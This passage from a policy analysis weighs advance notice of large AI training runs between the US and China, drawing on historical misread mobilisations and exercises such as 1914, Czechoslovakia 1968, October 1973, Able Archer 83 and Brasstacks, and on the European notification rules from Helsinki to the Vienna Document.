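Mark Daley, a professor and the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, worked through an imaginary agreement in August 2026 to see how these problems interact. Under the agreement, neither the United States nor China may carry out a training run that uses more than an agreed amount of compute on covered chips unless it declares the run in advance and allows monitoring.

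National laws require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A jointly controlled technical secretariat receives narrowly defined reports of chip use and compares them with chip inventories and other evidence. If it finds a discrepancy, it asks for managed access, a visit under agreed restrictions. The two states agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be. A real agreement would also need help from other countries that host chips or cloud services, but Daley leaves them out to keep the bargain between the two rivals clear.

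Neither country would have to limit its AI. Daley thinks they might accept the duty if both expected development to continue, neither expected a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and an emergency race to catch up would harm them more than secrecy would help them. He assumes this common interest but doesn't claim that it exists.

Even then, Daley argues, attempts to solve one problem can make another worse:

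1. A state fears that monitoring will reveal its secrets, so it restricts the data it hands over.
2. With less data, its rival has more doubts about whether it is complying.
3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use these doubts to demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying.

Better analysis doesn't necessarily break this loop, and it can make agreement harder. An AI system that can detect a forbidden run in a mass of records may also be able to infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking reports, especially if it combines them with satellite images, power data and job advertisements. A state that hands over records must also consider what its rival could extract from them years later with better tools.

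The third step draws heavily on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Daley concludes from it that instruments can measure how likely a violation is to escape detection, but only politicians can decide how much of that risk to accept. In the debate over a test ban, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would have worked depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents chose the ones that made cheating look easy. Supporters stressed how hard cheating would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. A compute threshold would lead to the same kind of dispute, for example over how to count a run that several companies share.

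Daley's first remedy, which he calls filterability, is for the monitoring system to separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and for the inspected state to be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks of this other information in six limited verification tasks. Daley admits that it is still conjecture whether anything like this would work against a hostile government.

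He also wants experts to test ways of cheating before opponents can use them as a political weapon. The tests would follow threat models agreed in advance, with open funding, independent replication and stated margins of error. A panel trusted by both sides would handle the sensitive tests and publish its conclusions but not its methods. Testing could begin before any agreement, as it did for methods of detecting nuclear explosions. A Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades on methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, though AI would need much shorter cycles. The agreement would need checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and graduated penalties, because detecting a run after somebody has copied the finished model is too late to provide a warning.

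Daley expects these measures to slow the loop without stopping it. He supports his argument with history but doesn't estimate how strong the loop would be, so it is hard to say how often it would prevent agreement. States can also leave the loop by settling for less certainty. The 1963 treaty, for example, covered only the tests that each side could detect from afar, and an agreement on AI might likewise begin with the largest runs. Notices without inspection would avoid the loop almost entirely, but receivers would still have the doubts that make monitoring attractive.

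### Would a state attack an AI project?

All these dangers would be far more serious if a government might attack a rival's data centre, and researchers disagree sharply about how likely that is. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, at the high end of the range and work by Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to preserve a balance of AI capabilities between states. They warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival.

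*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons both for and against expecting a state to attack a rival's AI programme. One reason against is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is still theoretical, and political leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Another is that cyberattacks might not stop the programme. Bombing its data centres might do more damage, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless.

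States have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could also make a crisis there more dangerous.

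A decisive advantage may not be possible. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence, which would make nuclear retaliation useless. Fearon replies that countermeasures could thwart such methods, and others expect espionage to eliminate any lead. Patell and Guest also doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but they point out that the fear of one could be enough to start a war.

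An open attack on a training run therefore seems unlikely at present, but the reasons could weaken. One reason is that leaders don't take the danger seriously, and a notice system that treated training runs like missile tests might lead them to see every large run as a military matter. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing towards superintelligence, but they think it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. The wording of notices, and which officials exchange them, could affect how dangerous the runs appear.

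### If the run could decide the race

A rough calculation shows what changes when a rival expects a run to bring a lasting advantage. Let q be the rival's estimate of the chance that the sender will gain such an advantage and use it against the rival. Let r be the chance that an attack would stop the run, L the loss that a successful attack would avert, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if

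q × r × L > C

Suppose L is 100 and C is 10. A government with q at 20% and r at 40% expects an attack to avert a loss of 8, which is less than C, so it waits. Then a notice arrives, giving the site and the starting date. Its peaceful explanation lowers q to 15%, but knowing where and when to strike raises r to 80%. The government now expects an attack to avert a loss of 12, so attacking has become worthwhile even though the notice reduced suspicion. To avoid this, the notice would have had to lower q below 12.5%.

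The figures are only illustrative, and r is unlikely to rise that much if intelligence services already know the site. A notice could also leave out the exact location, though the notice would then be harder to check. The size of L probably matters more. With r at 40%, a government that puts L at 100 will tolerate a q of up to 25%. If it thinks its survival is at stake and puts L at 500, it will tolerate only 5%. Nuclear retaliation could raise C so far that an open attack never makes sense, but C is much lower for secret sabotage.

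A peaceful explanation is also less convincing when the stakes are this high. A dominant state no longer needs a good reputation, and Patell and Guest warn that its leaders or their aims may also change. A sincere promise about the purpose of a run could therefore be worthless a year after the notice.

Accepting a loss to look peaceful may not help either. An aggressive state that expected to dominate its rivals would also accept a loss now, because it would gain even more than a peaceful state from avoiding a preventive war. The revenue that a developer lost during a waiting period would therefore be weak evidence of peaceful intentions.

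But a rival doesn't have to be completely reassured. Patell and Guest point out that it may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the sender will get one, or that the sender would use it to destroy other states. It may also expect to catch up later. With several such doubts, a modest change in belief could be enough to keep it from attacking. In the model in *Hedging for Better Bets*, a declining state protects itself through limited containment, so a rising state gains less by faking cooperation. Friendly signals then become credible enough to avert preventive war, even during large shifts of power. War remains possible when the declining state knows that the two states' goals are incompatible.

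The prospect of a lasting advantage would also affect which states give notice. Daley thinks that a state likely to fall behind might welcome a duty to warn, but that a leader expecting a durable advantage would have no incentive to accept one. Such a leader might instead join and announce its ordinary runs, but keep the decisive one secret. A rival that foresaw this would find the notices it received less than reassuring.

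## Historical cases of mobilisations and exercises that rivals misread

Governments that misread a rival's army have usually been able to see what it was doing. In July 1914 German agents noticed Russia's secret preparations within days. Western governments watched the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, gather troops around Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Israel watched Egypt's army line up along the Suez Canal in 1973. The Warsaw Pact knew the script of NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, and Pakistan could see India's Brasstacks exercise in the winter of 1986–87. In each case the observer had to guess the purpose. An advance notice states a purpose, so these cases give some idea of when stating one would help.

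### Russia's secret preparations in July 1914

Mobilisation means bringing forces from peacetime to wartime readiness. In 1914 this took days or weeks, and Germany's Schlieffen Plan relied on Russia being slow. Most of the German army would go west and defeat France while a small force held the eastern border. Each day Russia prepared before Germany responded made the plan less likely to work. Russian planners treated the time required for general mobilisation as one of their key factors, according to 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)*. Turner writes in *Russian Mobilization 1914* that the French and Russian general staffs knew the outline of the German plan.

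On 23 July Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally, gave Serbia an ultimatum over the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne. Russia, an ally of France, supported Serbia. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on preparations short of mobilisation, and on 26 July it put into force a regulation on the "Period Preparatory to War". The army recalled troops from summer camps, strengthened units near the border and prepared the railways so that general mobilisation could go faster if ordered.

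Russia did not announce these measures, despite warnings of the danger. On 25 July the British ambassador told the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, that Germany would probably declare war at once if Russia mobilised. A day later Germany instructed its ambassador to say that even preparatory measures would force Germany to mobilise. In response, the Russian war minister gave the German military attaché his word of honour that nobody had ordered mobilisation, which was true only in a narrow sense. On 29 July Sazonov assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany.

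In *New Light on 1914?* (2017), Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate what these preparations meant. Trachtenberg calls Sazonov's assurance untrue and quotes a Russian document of November 1912 that recommends "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy's fears while preparations continue. He takes the secrecy as evidence that Russian leaders knew the risk, since they could have taken harmless steps openly.

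Germany's army intelligence service soon uncovered the secret by sending travellers into Russia to look for signs of war. Ulrich Trumpener concludes in his 1976 article *War Premeditated?* that army leaders in Berlin knew more about the scope and pace of the Russian measures than the diplomatic records suggest. On 28 July the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wrote that Germany's military position was getting worse from day to day. He was right, but he couldn't tell from the reports whether Russia meant to fight or only to be ready. Germany's diplomats, unlike its army leaders, thought that Russia was bluffing.

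Russia did openly announce one step, a partial mobilisation. On 28 July it told Berlin that it would mobilise in four military districts the next day because of Austria-Hungary, and that it had no aggressive intentions towards Germany. According to Trachtenberg, news of the mobilisation on 29 July convinced the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that Russia was not bluffing, and at three the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement. The announcement did little to reassure the German generals, who knew that Russia was also preparing in districts facing Germany.

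Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. The next day Germany declared a state of war emergency and sent an ultimatum, and on 1 August it declared war. Turner regards the German steps of 31 July as only technically the first act of aggression. Russia's false assurances also helped Germany present itself as the victim. The German government soon published *The German White-Book* (1914), a collection of telegrams whose title page accused Russia and its ruler of having "betrayed Germany's confidence".

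Historians still argue over whether the First World War began by accident. Some hold that political leaders tried to step back but military schedules forced them to continue, a view that A. J. P. Taylor called "war by timetable" and Barbara Tuchman made popular. Trachtenberg accepts that Russia's general mobilisation cut off talks that might have led to a settlement. But he points out that governments had begun to look for a settlement only because military measures had made war likely. Those same measures then left too little time to reach one, and the leaders who ordered them understood the danger.

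Dale Copeland gives a harsher account in the same forum, arguing that Germany preferred a continental war in 1914 to a limited punishment of Serbia because Russia would soon be too strong to fight. On this account, the exact order of the mobilisations is a distraction. Stephen Schuker takes a similar view, and Fritz Fischer had argued earlier that Germany would have gone to war even without Russia's general mobilisation. Robert Jervis, who introduces the forum, doubts that historians will ever agree for long.

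On any of these accounts, the belief in the advantage of attacking first that Jervis (1976) described made the crisis worse. Van Evera (1984) points out that the machine gun, barbed wire and railways were in fact strengthening defence.

If Copeland is right, no message could have prevented the war, because Germany's decision did not rest on a misunderstanding. If Trachtenberg is right, openness might have gained some time, but an honest notice would have been alarming, because Russia would have had to tell Germany that it was preparing for a war that might include Germany and that it wanted a head start. Sending the notice would also have given up that head start. A limit that Germany could check, such as a halt to preparations in the districts bordering Germany, would have been more useful than an explanation. The same would apply to a government that rushed into a large training run to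 avoid falling behind.

### Exercises as cover in Czechoslovakia, 1968

In the spring of 1968 the Communist government of Czechoslovakia relaxed censorship and promised reforms, and Soviet leaders feared losing control of the country. In June the Warsaw Pact held an exercise called Šumava on Czechoslovak territory, and Soviet troops stayed for weeks after it ended. Further exercises followed around the country's borders in July and August. One of them, a supply exercise, let the Soviet army call up reservists, take over civilian lorries and store fuel close to the border.

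The Soviet press announced the supply exercise. During the night of 20 August 1968, troops from the Soviet Union, Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria invaded Czechoslovakia. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) cites the episode as an example of exercises used as cover for bringing in troops.

Western analysts had followed the Soviet build-up before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, but many thought it was meant to put pressure on the Czechoslovak government. That was a reasonable guess, since Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders had met at the beginning of August and seemed to have settled their dispute. President Lyndon Johnson learned of the invasion on the evening it began, when the Soviet ambassador came to the White House to tell him that it should not harm relations with the United States. The message was honest about Soviet intentions towards the United States, but it came too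 late to help anyone in Prague.

A duty to give notice would not have protected Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union had publicly explained its preparations, and the explanation made them look innocent. The best sign that something was wrong was that Soviet troops did not go home when the Šumava exercise ended. Notice can still have some value if it includes an end date, because observers can check whether the activity stops by then.

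### Egypt's exercise of October 1973

Israel had occupied Egypt's Sinai peninsula since 1967, and the two armies faced each other across the Suez Canal. In the spring of 1973 Egypt moved troops towards the canal and threatened war. Eli Zeira, Israel's director of military intelligence, thought an attack unlikely, but the Israeli army went on a higher alert, called Blue-White, from April to August. The alert is usually estimated to have cost at least $10 million. No attack came. Egypt may have been bluffing or may have postponed a real attack, but Zeira seemed to have been right and the officers who had wanted the alert to have wasted money.

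On 1 October Egypt began a large exercise called Tahrir 41, which gave it a reason to bring troops, guns and bridging equipment to the canal. Most of the soldiers believed it was an exercise. Egypt had called up and released reservists about twenty times that year, and on 4 October it announced it was releasing some of the latest group.

Zeira's staff accepted the exercise as genuine. They relied on an assumption, which Israelis later called "the Concept", that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could hit targets deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. A young intelligence officer in the south, Binyamin Siman-Tov, wrote that the exercise might be hiding preparations for war, but his superior did not pass on the warning. On 5 October, as Soviet families hurriedly left Egypt and Syria, Zeira still thought war improbable. Israel put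 its regular forces on full alert but did not call up the reserves, on which its defence depended.

Israeli officials also considered the possibility that Egypt and Syria feared an Israeli attack, so they asked the United States to assure both governments that Israel was not planning one. Neither government was worried about this, and both were about to attack Israel. Before dawn on 6 October, a secret source warned the Israelis that war would come that day, and Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon.

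Judging the exercise harmless was less foolish than it looks. A simple statistical rule estimates the chance of an event by adding one to the number of times it has happened and two to the number of occasions on which it could have. After twenty harmless call-ups, the result is:

chance that the next call-up means war = (0 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2) = about 5%

Treating a 5% probability as a reason to do nothing was a worse error than the estimate itself. At that probability, an alert that costs $10 million is worth ordering if it would avert more than $200 million in losses ($10 million ÷ 0.05). More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Calling up the reserves earlier would have been worth the money even if it had averted only a small part of the damage, but after the spring alert the expense looked like another waste.

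Any notice Egypt gave of its exercise would have been part of the deception. The hurried departure of Soviet families was valuable evidence because an exercise would not explain it. A detailed notice could help observers find such evidence if they treated it as a list of expected activities and investigated anything missing from it.

### Able Archer 83

Ten years later, according to some accounts, Soviet leaders made the opposite mistake to Israel's and took a genuine exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. The exercise, Able Archer, was NATO's yearly rehearsal of the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters practise giving and passing on orders without deploying large forces. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, as the last part of a series called Autumn Forge. In the scenario, the Soviet Union invaded Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway, then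 attacked West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes.

The exercise came at a bad time. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and new American nuclear missiles were about to arrive in Western Europe. Some features of the exercises could also look alarming. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers in 170 flights under radio silence, new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, and aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Some messages moved imaginary forces through every alert stage up to the highest.

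NATO had no duty to give notice of Able Archer. The European rule then in force, part of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, covered manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops, and a command-post exercise moves hardly any. According to Miles, the US National Security Council still tried to show Soviet observers that the exercise was a rehearsal by keeping President Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of it.

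#### The case for a real scare

Much of the evidence for a scare comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer stationed in London who was spying for Britain. He recalled telegrams from Moscow on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, and concluded that KGB headquarters feared a countdown to nuclear war. He linked this fear to RYaN, a Warsaw Pact project for detecting preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. Soviet war plans often used exercises as cover for an attack, which would explain why Soviet officers might suspect NATO of doing the same.

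In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which is independent of the US intelligence agencies, reviewed hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The Board had "little doubt" that the Able Archer 83 exercise had genuinely worried the Soviets, according to its report as quoted by Jones and colleagues. It listed at least 36 Soviet intelligence flights and the movement of nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to the units that would use them. The Soviet air forces also stopped all other flights from 4 to 10 November 1983, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat.

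#### The case against it

Miles looked for signs of this fear in the archives of former Warsaw Pact states and found evidence against it. East German officers knew much of the scenario in advance, and explained in one report that its nuclear part did not reflect NATO's real view of the international situation. Similar exercises had taken place every year. An East German spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war. Soviet officers also monitored the lines that would carry an order to use nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real one.

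RYaN was not ready to guide decisions either. The Warsaw Pact services did not settle its final list of 292 indicators until 1986. The indicators under discussion included full car parks at government buildings, blood drives, transfers of money to neutral countries and the mass slaughter of livestock. KGB stations had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it, so an alarming telegram from a station is weak evidence of what anyone in Moscow thought.

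Soviet leaders did not act as if they expected an attack. They held an emergency meeting after the Korean airliner was shot down, but their first meeting after Able Archer dealt only with domestic matters. Several officials who should have known of a scare, including Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member of the leadership, later said that the exercise had never come to their attention. The Warsaw Pact also ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise scenario moved to nuclear weapons.

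The dates give Miles some further support. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) uses an American after-action report to correct an earlier claim that Able Archer lasted from 2 to 11 November. If it began on the 7th, the halt in Soviet flights started three days before it, too early to be a reaction to the exercise itself. General caution about Autumn Forge would explain the timing better, and so might the Soviet national holiday on 7 November, which was the reason missile crews were given for their higher alert.

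#### The alert that American commanders missed

Some Soviet forces did prepare to use nuclear weapons. *End of Tour Report Addendum* (Perroots, 1989) cites an intelligence report that all units of the Soviet 4th Air Army had taken part in an alert that "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". Leonard Perroots, who was in charge of intelligence for the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise, had seen signs of an alert in East Germany but thought them too weak to justify raising the alert level of real American forces. The report on the 4th Air Army came only in December, and the American warning system never registered that alert.

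In his letter, which the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has posted online, Perroots wrote that he was "uncertain what advice" he would have given if he had known the full picture. The Board praised him for acting on instinct and noted that he had no guidance on what the Soviet moves might mean. Better information could therefore have made the situation more dangerous, because if American forces had raised their own alert, Soviet commanders would have seen real preparations during a simulated nuclear war. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's response to the letter acknowledged intelligence failures and possible "serious escalatory consequences".

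The record is incomplete because the KGB's archives are closed and the State Department has removed 15 pages on Able Archer from its official history, as the National Security Archive's *The Censored History of Able Archer 83* reports. Miles (2021), in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*, still rejects the idea that the exercise nearly led to war. Most likely, some Soviet commanders treated the exercise as a reason to get ready, but the political leadership never considered striking first. Even the Board admitted that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to judge.

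Notice of the exercise would have told the Warsaw Pact little that its spies had not already reported. The officers who knew the scenario stayed calm, which supports openness. But anyone who suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack would have seen an official announcement as part of the cover. American commanders had more to gain from a rule that applied to the Soviet response, because the Soviet alert surprised them.

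### Brasstacks

India's Brasstacks exercise used real troops, several hundred thousand by most accounts. In the winter of 1986–87, General Krishnaswamy Sundarji, the head of the Indian army, assembled them in the desert state of Rajasthan, near the border with Pakistan, to test new ways of fighting with tanks and motorised infantry. Pakistani officers asked about the exercise over the hotline between the two armies and found the answers inadequate. The troops' location was well suited to an attack through the province of Sindh that could cut Pakistan in two.

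As a precaution, Pakistan kept its troops in the field after their winter exercises had ended, and in January it moved an armoured reserve to positions facing the Indian state of Punjab. The Indian government was fighting Sikh separatists there and feared that Pakistan would try to cut the state off from the rest of the country. India rushed troops to Punjab and put its forces on alert. Each army was now preparing to meet an attack and could cite the other's preparations as evidence that one was coming.

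The crisis ended quickly once the governments talked. The two prime ministers spoke by telephone, and officials who met in New Delhi agreed on 4 February to withdraw troops from one part of the border at a time. Later that month Pakistan's president, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, attended a cricket match in Jaipur as a gesture of goodwill. India held the last phase of Brasstacks in front of foreign diplomats and journalists. The two countries later agreed to give each other notice of large exercises.

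Of these cases, Brasstacks best supports giving advance notice. Pakistan lacked basic facts that India could easily have supplied, such as the number of troops, the area and the end date. It is less certain that Pakistan would have believed them. Some Indian officers have since suggested that Sundarji hoped to provoke a war while India could still destroy Pakistan's nuclear programme. If they are right, India could not have sent an honest notice without giving up the plan.

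Notice of the exercise would also have covered only the first half of the crisis. The most dangerous weeks began with Pakistan's troop movements, which nobody had planned months ahead. A state that started a training run in response to a rival's notice would have the same difficulty. If the rules required several weeks' warning, it would have to either wait while its rival moved ahead or start at once and break the rules when suspicion was highest.

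### What the cases have in common

The cases contain three different errors, and notice would have had a different effect on each.

| Error | Cases | Probable effect of notice |
|---|---|---|
| A rival feared harmless activity | Brasstacks, if it was only an exercise; Able Archer 83, as far as anyone feared it | Useful for Brasstacks; slight for Able Archer |
| A rival excused hostile activity | Czechoslovakia in 1968; Egypt in 1973 | None, or more cover for the attacker |
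| A rival took preparations meant to deter for preparations to attack | Russia in 1914, on Trachtenberg's reading; Pakistan in January 1987 | Slight without limits or talks |

Brasstacks would correspond to an ordinary commercial training run that a foreign government mistakes for a bid for dominance. Egypt's exercise would be like a decisive run that its developer passes off as the next routine product. The Russian preparations of 1914 would be closer to a run that a government starts mainly to show that it can keep up, because the rival can't tell whether that government wants to keep up or to win.

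Schelling's trade-off between the two kinds of warning error applies here too. A government that remembers October 1973 will want to respond to every large exercise, even after hearing an innocent explanation, and will sometimes frighten a harmless neighbour. One that remembers Brasstacks will want to ask questions first, and an attacker can use the delay. A notice system has to work for both, and the sender usually can't know which kind of government it is dealing with.

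The comparison with AI is also loose because the timescales differ. Troops at a border can attack within hours, which is why Israel and Germany had so little time to find out what their rivals wanted. A training run is much slower, and somebody still has to put the finished model to use, so a worried government would normally have time to ask about it, as India and Pakistan eventually did.

Five famous cases cannot show how often rivals misread mobilisations and exercises. Historians study these cases because war broke out or seemed close, while exercises that alarmed nobody leave little trace. For example, Warsaw Pact observers followed Able Archer in 1980 and 1981 without alarm, and few people have heard of those exercises. Successful notices may also go unrecorded, because the crises they prevented never happened. Whether notice would have helped in the famous cases also depends on what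 leaders intended, and historians dispute the intentions of Germany in 1914, Egypt in the spring of 1973 and India in 1986.

There are so few examples that reinterpreting one can change the overall conclusion, a point Miles makes about nuclear crises in general. If he is right about 1983, the best-known story of a harmless exercise almost starting a nuclear war is no longer evidence that such a mistake is likely, and the argument for notice depends much more on Brasstacks.

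## The record of European agreements on notice of troop exercises

In 1975 almost every state in Europe, the United States and Canada agreed to give one another advance notice of large troop exercises. The rules have since become stricter, and the current version is the Vienna Document. Because the rules have applied in ordinary years, during several crises and during the preparations for a major war, they offer the fullest evidence on how states treat a duty to give notice.

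### How the rules tightened

Thirty-five states signed the Helsinki Final Act in August 1975. Its *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* was meant to reduce the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities". A state that planned a manoeuvre of more than 25,000 troops would tell the others at least 21 days ahead, or as early as possible if it planned the manoeuvre later. The commitment was weak because it rested "upon a voluntary basis", each state decided whether to invite observers, and no state had a right to inspect. The Soviet Union had to report only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European borders. In September 1981 it announced the exercise Zapad-81 without giving the number of troops, and the US government called this a violation.

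Talks on stricter rules opened in Stockholm in January 1984, two months after Able Archer 83. NATO wanted 45 days' notice, much lower notification thresholds and on-site inspection, while the Soviet Union preferred general declarations. According to the historical introduction to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, a deal became possible only when the Soviet Union accepted inspection in the late summer of 1986.

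The last big dispute was about the threshold. The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* reported that NATO accepted a higher figure than it had wanted, while the Soviet Union lowered its figure slightly. The resulting threshold of 13,000 troops was a compromise between two negotiating positions, not a judgment that smaller forces were harmless. A compute threshold in a treaty would probably be set the same way.

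The Stockholm rules required 42 days' notice of any exercise with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and they covered Soviet territory as far as the Urals. Each state also had to send the others a calendar of the next year's exercises by 15 November. A state could not hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar included it, or one of more than 75,000 unless it had announced the exercise a year before that calendar was due. These last two rules limited exercises as well as requiring notice of them, so a government could no longer assemble a huge army at a few weeks' notice and call it an exercise without breaking the agreement.

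The first Vienna Document followed in 1990, with new editions in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. It applies to the 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki talks. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), members also exchange data on their forces and major weapons every December, and since 2012 the rules have encouraged them to give notice of their most significant exercises below the thresholds.

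| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size that requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Size that requires observers | None | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
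| Inspection on request | No | Yes, up to three a year in each state | Yes, up to three a year in each state |
| Deadline for explaining unusual activity | None | None, but "timely" | 48 hours |

(Landings from the sea or air have lower thresholds.)

Under Chapter III of the Vienna Document, on risk reduction, a state worried about a rival's unusual military activity can demand an explanation within 48 hours. If the answer doesn't satisfy it, it can call a meeting with the rival, and then a meeting of all participating states. Unlike the duties to give notice and invite observers, this procedure applies regardless of how many troops or weapons are involved.

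All these rules are politically binding, which means governments have promised to follow them but no court can enforce them. The document sets no penalty for breaking them.

### What a notice contains and how an inspection works

The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) sets out an agreed form for notices. For an ordinary land exercise, the organising state has to give:

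- the name and general purpose of the exercise, the states taking part and the level of command
- the number of troops, divisions, tanks, anti-tank missile launchers, artillery pieces and helicopters, and the planned number of aircraft flights
- the area, with map coordinates where appropriate
- the start and end dates of each phase, from the transfer of troops to their recovery afterwards, with the tactical purpose of each
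- any changes from the annual calendar, and any connection with other exercises that require notice

Most of these details are easy to check from the ground or by satellite. The dates of the phases let other states check each step, including the troops' departure. The general purpose is the only item nobody can observe directly. A notice of a training run could use much of this form, listing chips instead of tanks and giving separate dates for pre-training and reinforcement learning. However, outsiders could observe a smaller share of the details.

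If a state doubts that another is keeping the rules, it can ask for an inspection:

1. The request names the area and gives reasons for the doubt. The host may dispute the reasons, but the dispute must not delay the inspection.
2. The host replies within 24 hours and lets the team into the country within 36 hours of the request.
3. Up to four inspectors spend up to 48 hours in the area, on the ground, in the air or both. They bring their own maps, cameras and binoculars, and officials of the host state accompany them.
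4. The inspecting state sends a report to all the others.

Inspectors may not enter restricted sites, military installations, ships, vehicles or aircraft. These exceptions matter little when inspectors are checking whether a division is out in the fields, but similar exceptions in a data centre would keep them from examining the chips and their records.

A host state must accept up to three inspections a year, but no more than one from the same state. These limits protect it from constant visits, but if three inspections take place early in the year, even by friendly states, the host can refuse all others until the next year.

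Observers have less freedom than inspectors. The host invites up to two observers from each state and gives them maps, daily briefings and a guided programme. Their task is to confirm that the exercise is "non-threatening in character" and matches its notice.

### How much states have used the rules

The first inspection under the Stockholm rules took place in August 1987, when an American team visited a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Inspections then became routine. From 1992 to 2012, states carried out an average of about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year. In an evaluation visit, officers check the data that a state has declared about a particular unit.

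Governments kept using the system when relations were bad. In April 2015, a year after annexing Crimea, Russia used the Vienna Document to send inspectors to Joint Warrior, a British-led exercise off Scotland. PIR Center (2022), a Russian research organisation, still counted the document among the few working mechanisms of military cooperation in Europe. Governments held emergency meetings about unusual activity much less often, with fewer than eleven by mid-February 2022.

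These figures show that rival armies can exchange notices and visits for decades without too great a burden, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a similar routine for training runs. They provide little evidence about whether the routine prevented any conflict. Most of the visits took place when few European governments expected a war, and a state with nothing to hide loses little by accepting four inspectors for two days.

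### Staying below the threshold

A government can avoid giving notice of an exercise by dividing it into parts, because the duty applies to each exercise under a single operational command. If 24,000 soldiers train together under one command, their government has to give notice and invite observers. If the same soldiers train at the same time in three exercises of 8,000, each with its own command, it has to do neither.

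NATO governments have long accused Russia of splitting large exercises into a mix of regular and snap exercises, each below the 13,000 troops at which it would have had to invite observers (Rosa-Hernández, 2023, *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*). In a snap exercise, the troops taking part get no advance warning.

Snap exercises have been exempt from the 42-day rule since the Stockholm agreement. A government has to give notice of a large one only when it begins, and has to invite observers only if it lasts longer than 72 hours. The exemption is sensible because an army can't test how quickly its troops react to a surprise if foreign governments have known the date for six weeks. Russia defended its snap exercises on these grounds. But exercises that start without warning also look the most like the start of an attack, so the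 exemption removes advance notice where neighbours need it most. By late 2020, both Western and Russian forces were holding more snap exercises near their common borders.

The rules also exclude fleets and air forces unless they take part in a land exercise or a landing. The rules reflect governments' worry in the 1980s about tanks crossing a border.

An agreement on training runs would have the same gaps. A developer could divide one run between two companies or two stages, each just under the compute threshold, or could say that a sudden delivery of chips had made a run possible at short notice. The Stockholm form had a line for connections with other exercises, which partly addressed splitting, but it covered only exercises that already required notice. A better rule would add up related activities before comparing them with the threshold, though governments would then argue about which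 ones were related.

#### Zapad 2017 and Zapad 2021

Russia and Belarus hold a large joint exercise called Zapad every few years. For the September 2017 exercise they announced 12,700 soldiers, 7,200 from Belarus and 5,500 from Russia, which was 300 below the number at which observers become compulsory. Western officials and analysts predicted that up to 100,000 would take part. A week before the exercise began, Ukraine's president, Petro Poroshenko, said there was growing evidence that Russia was preparing for "an offensive war of continental proportions".

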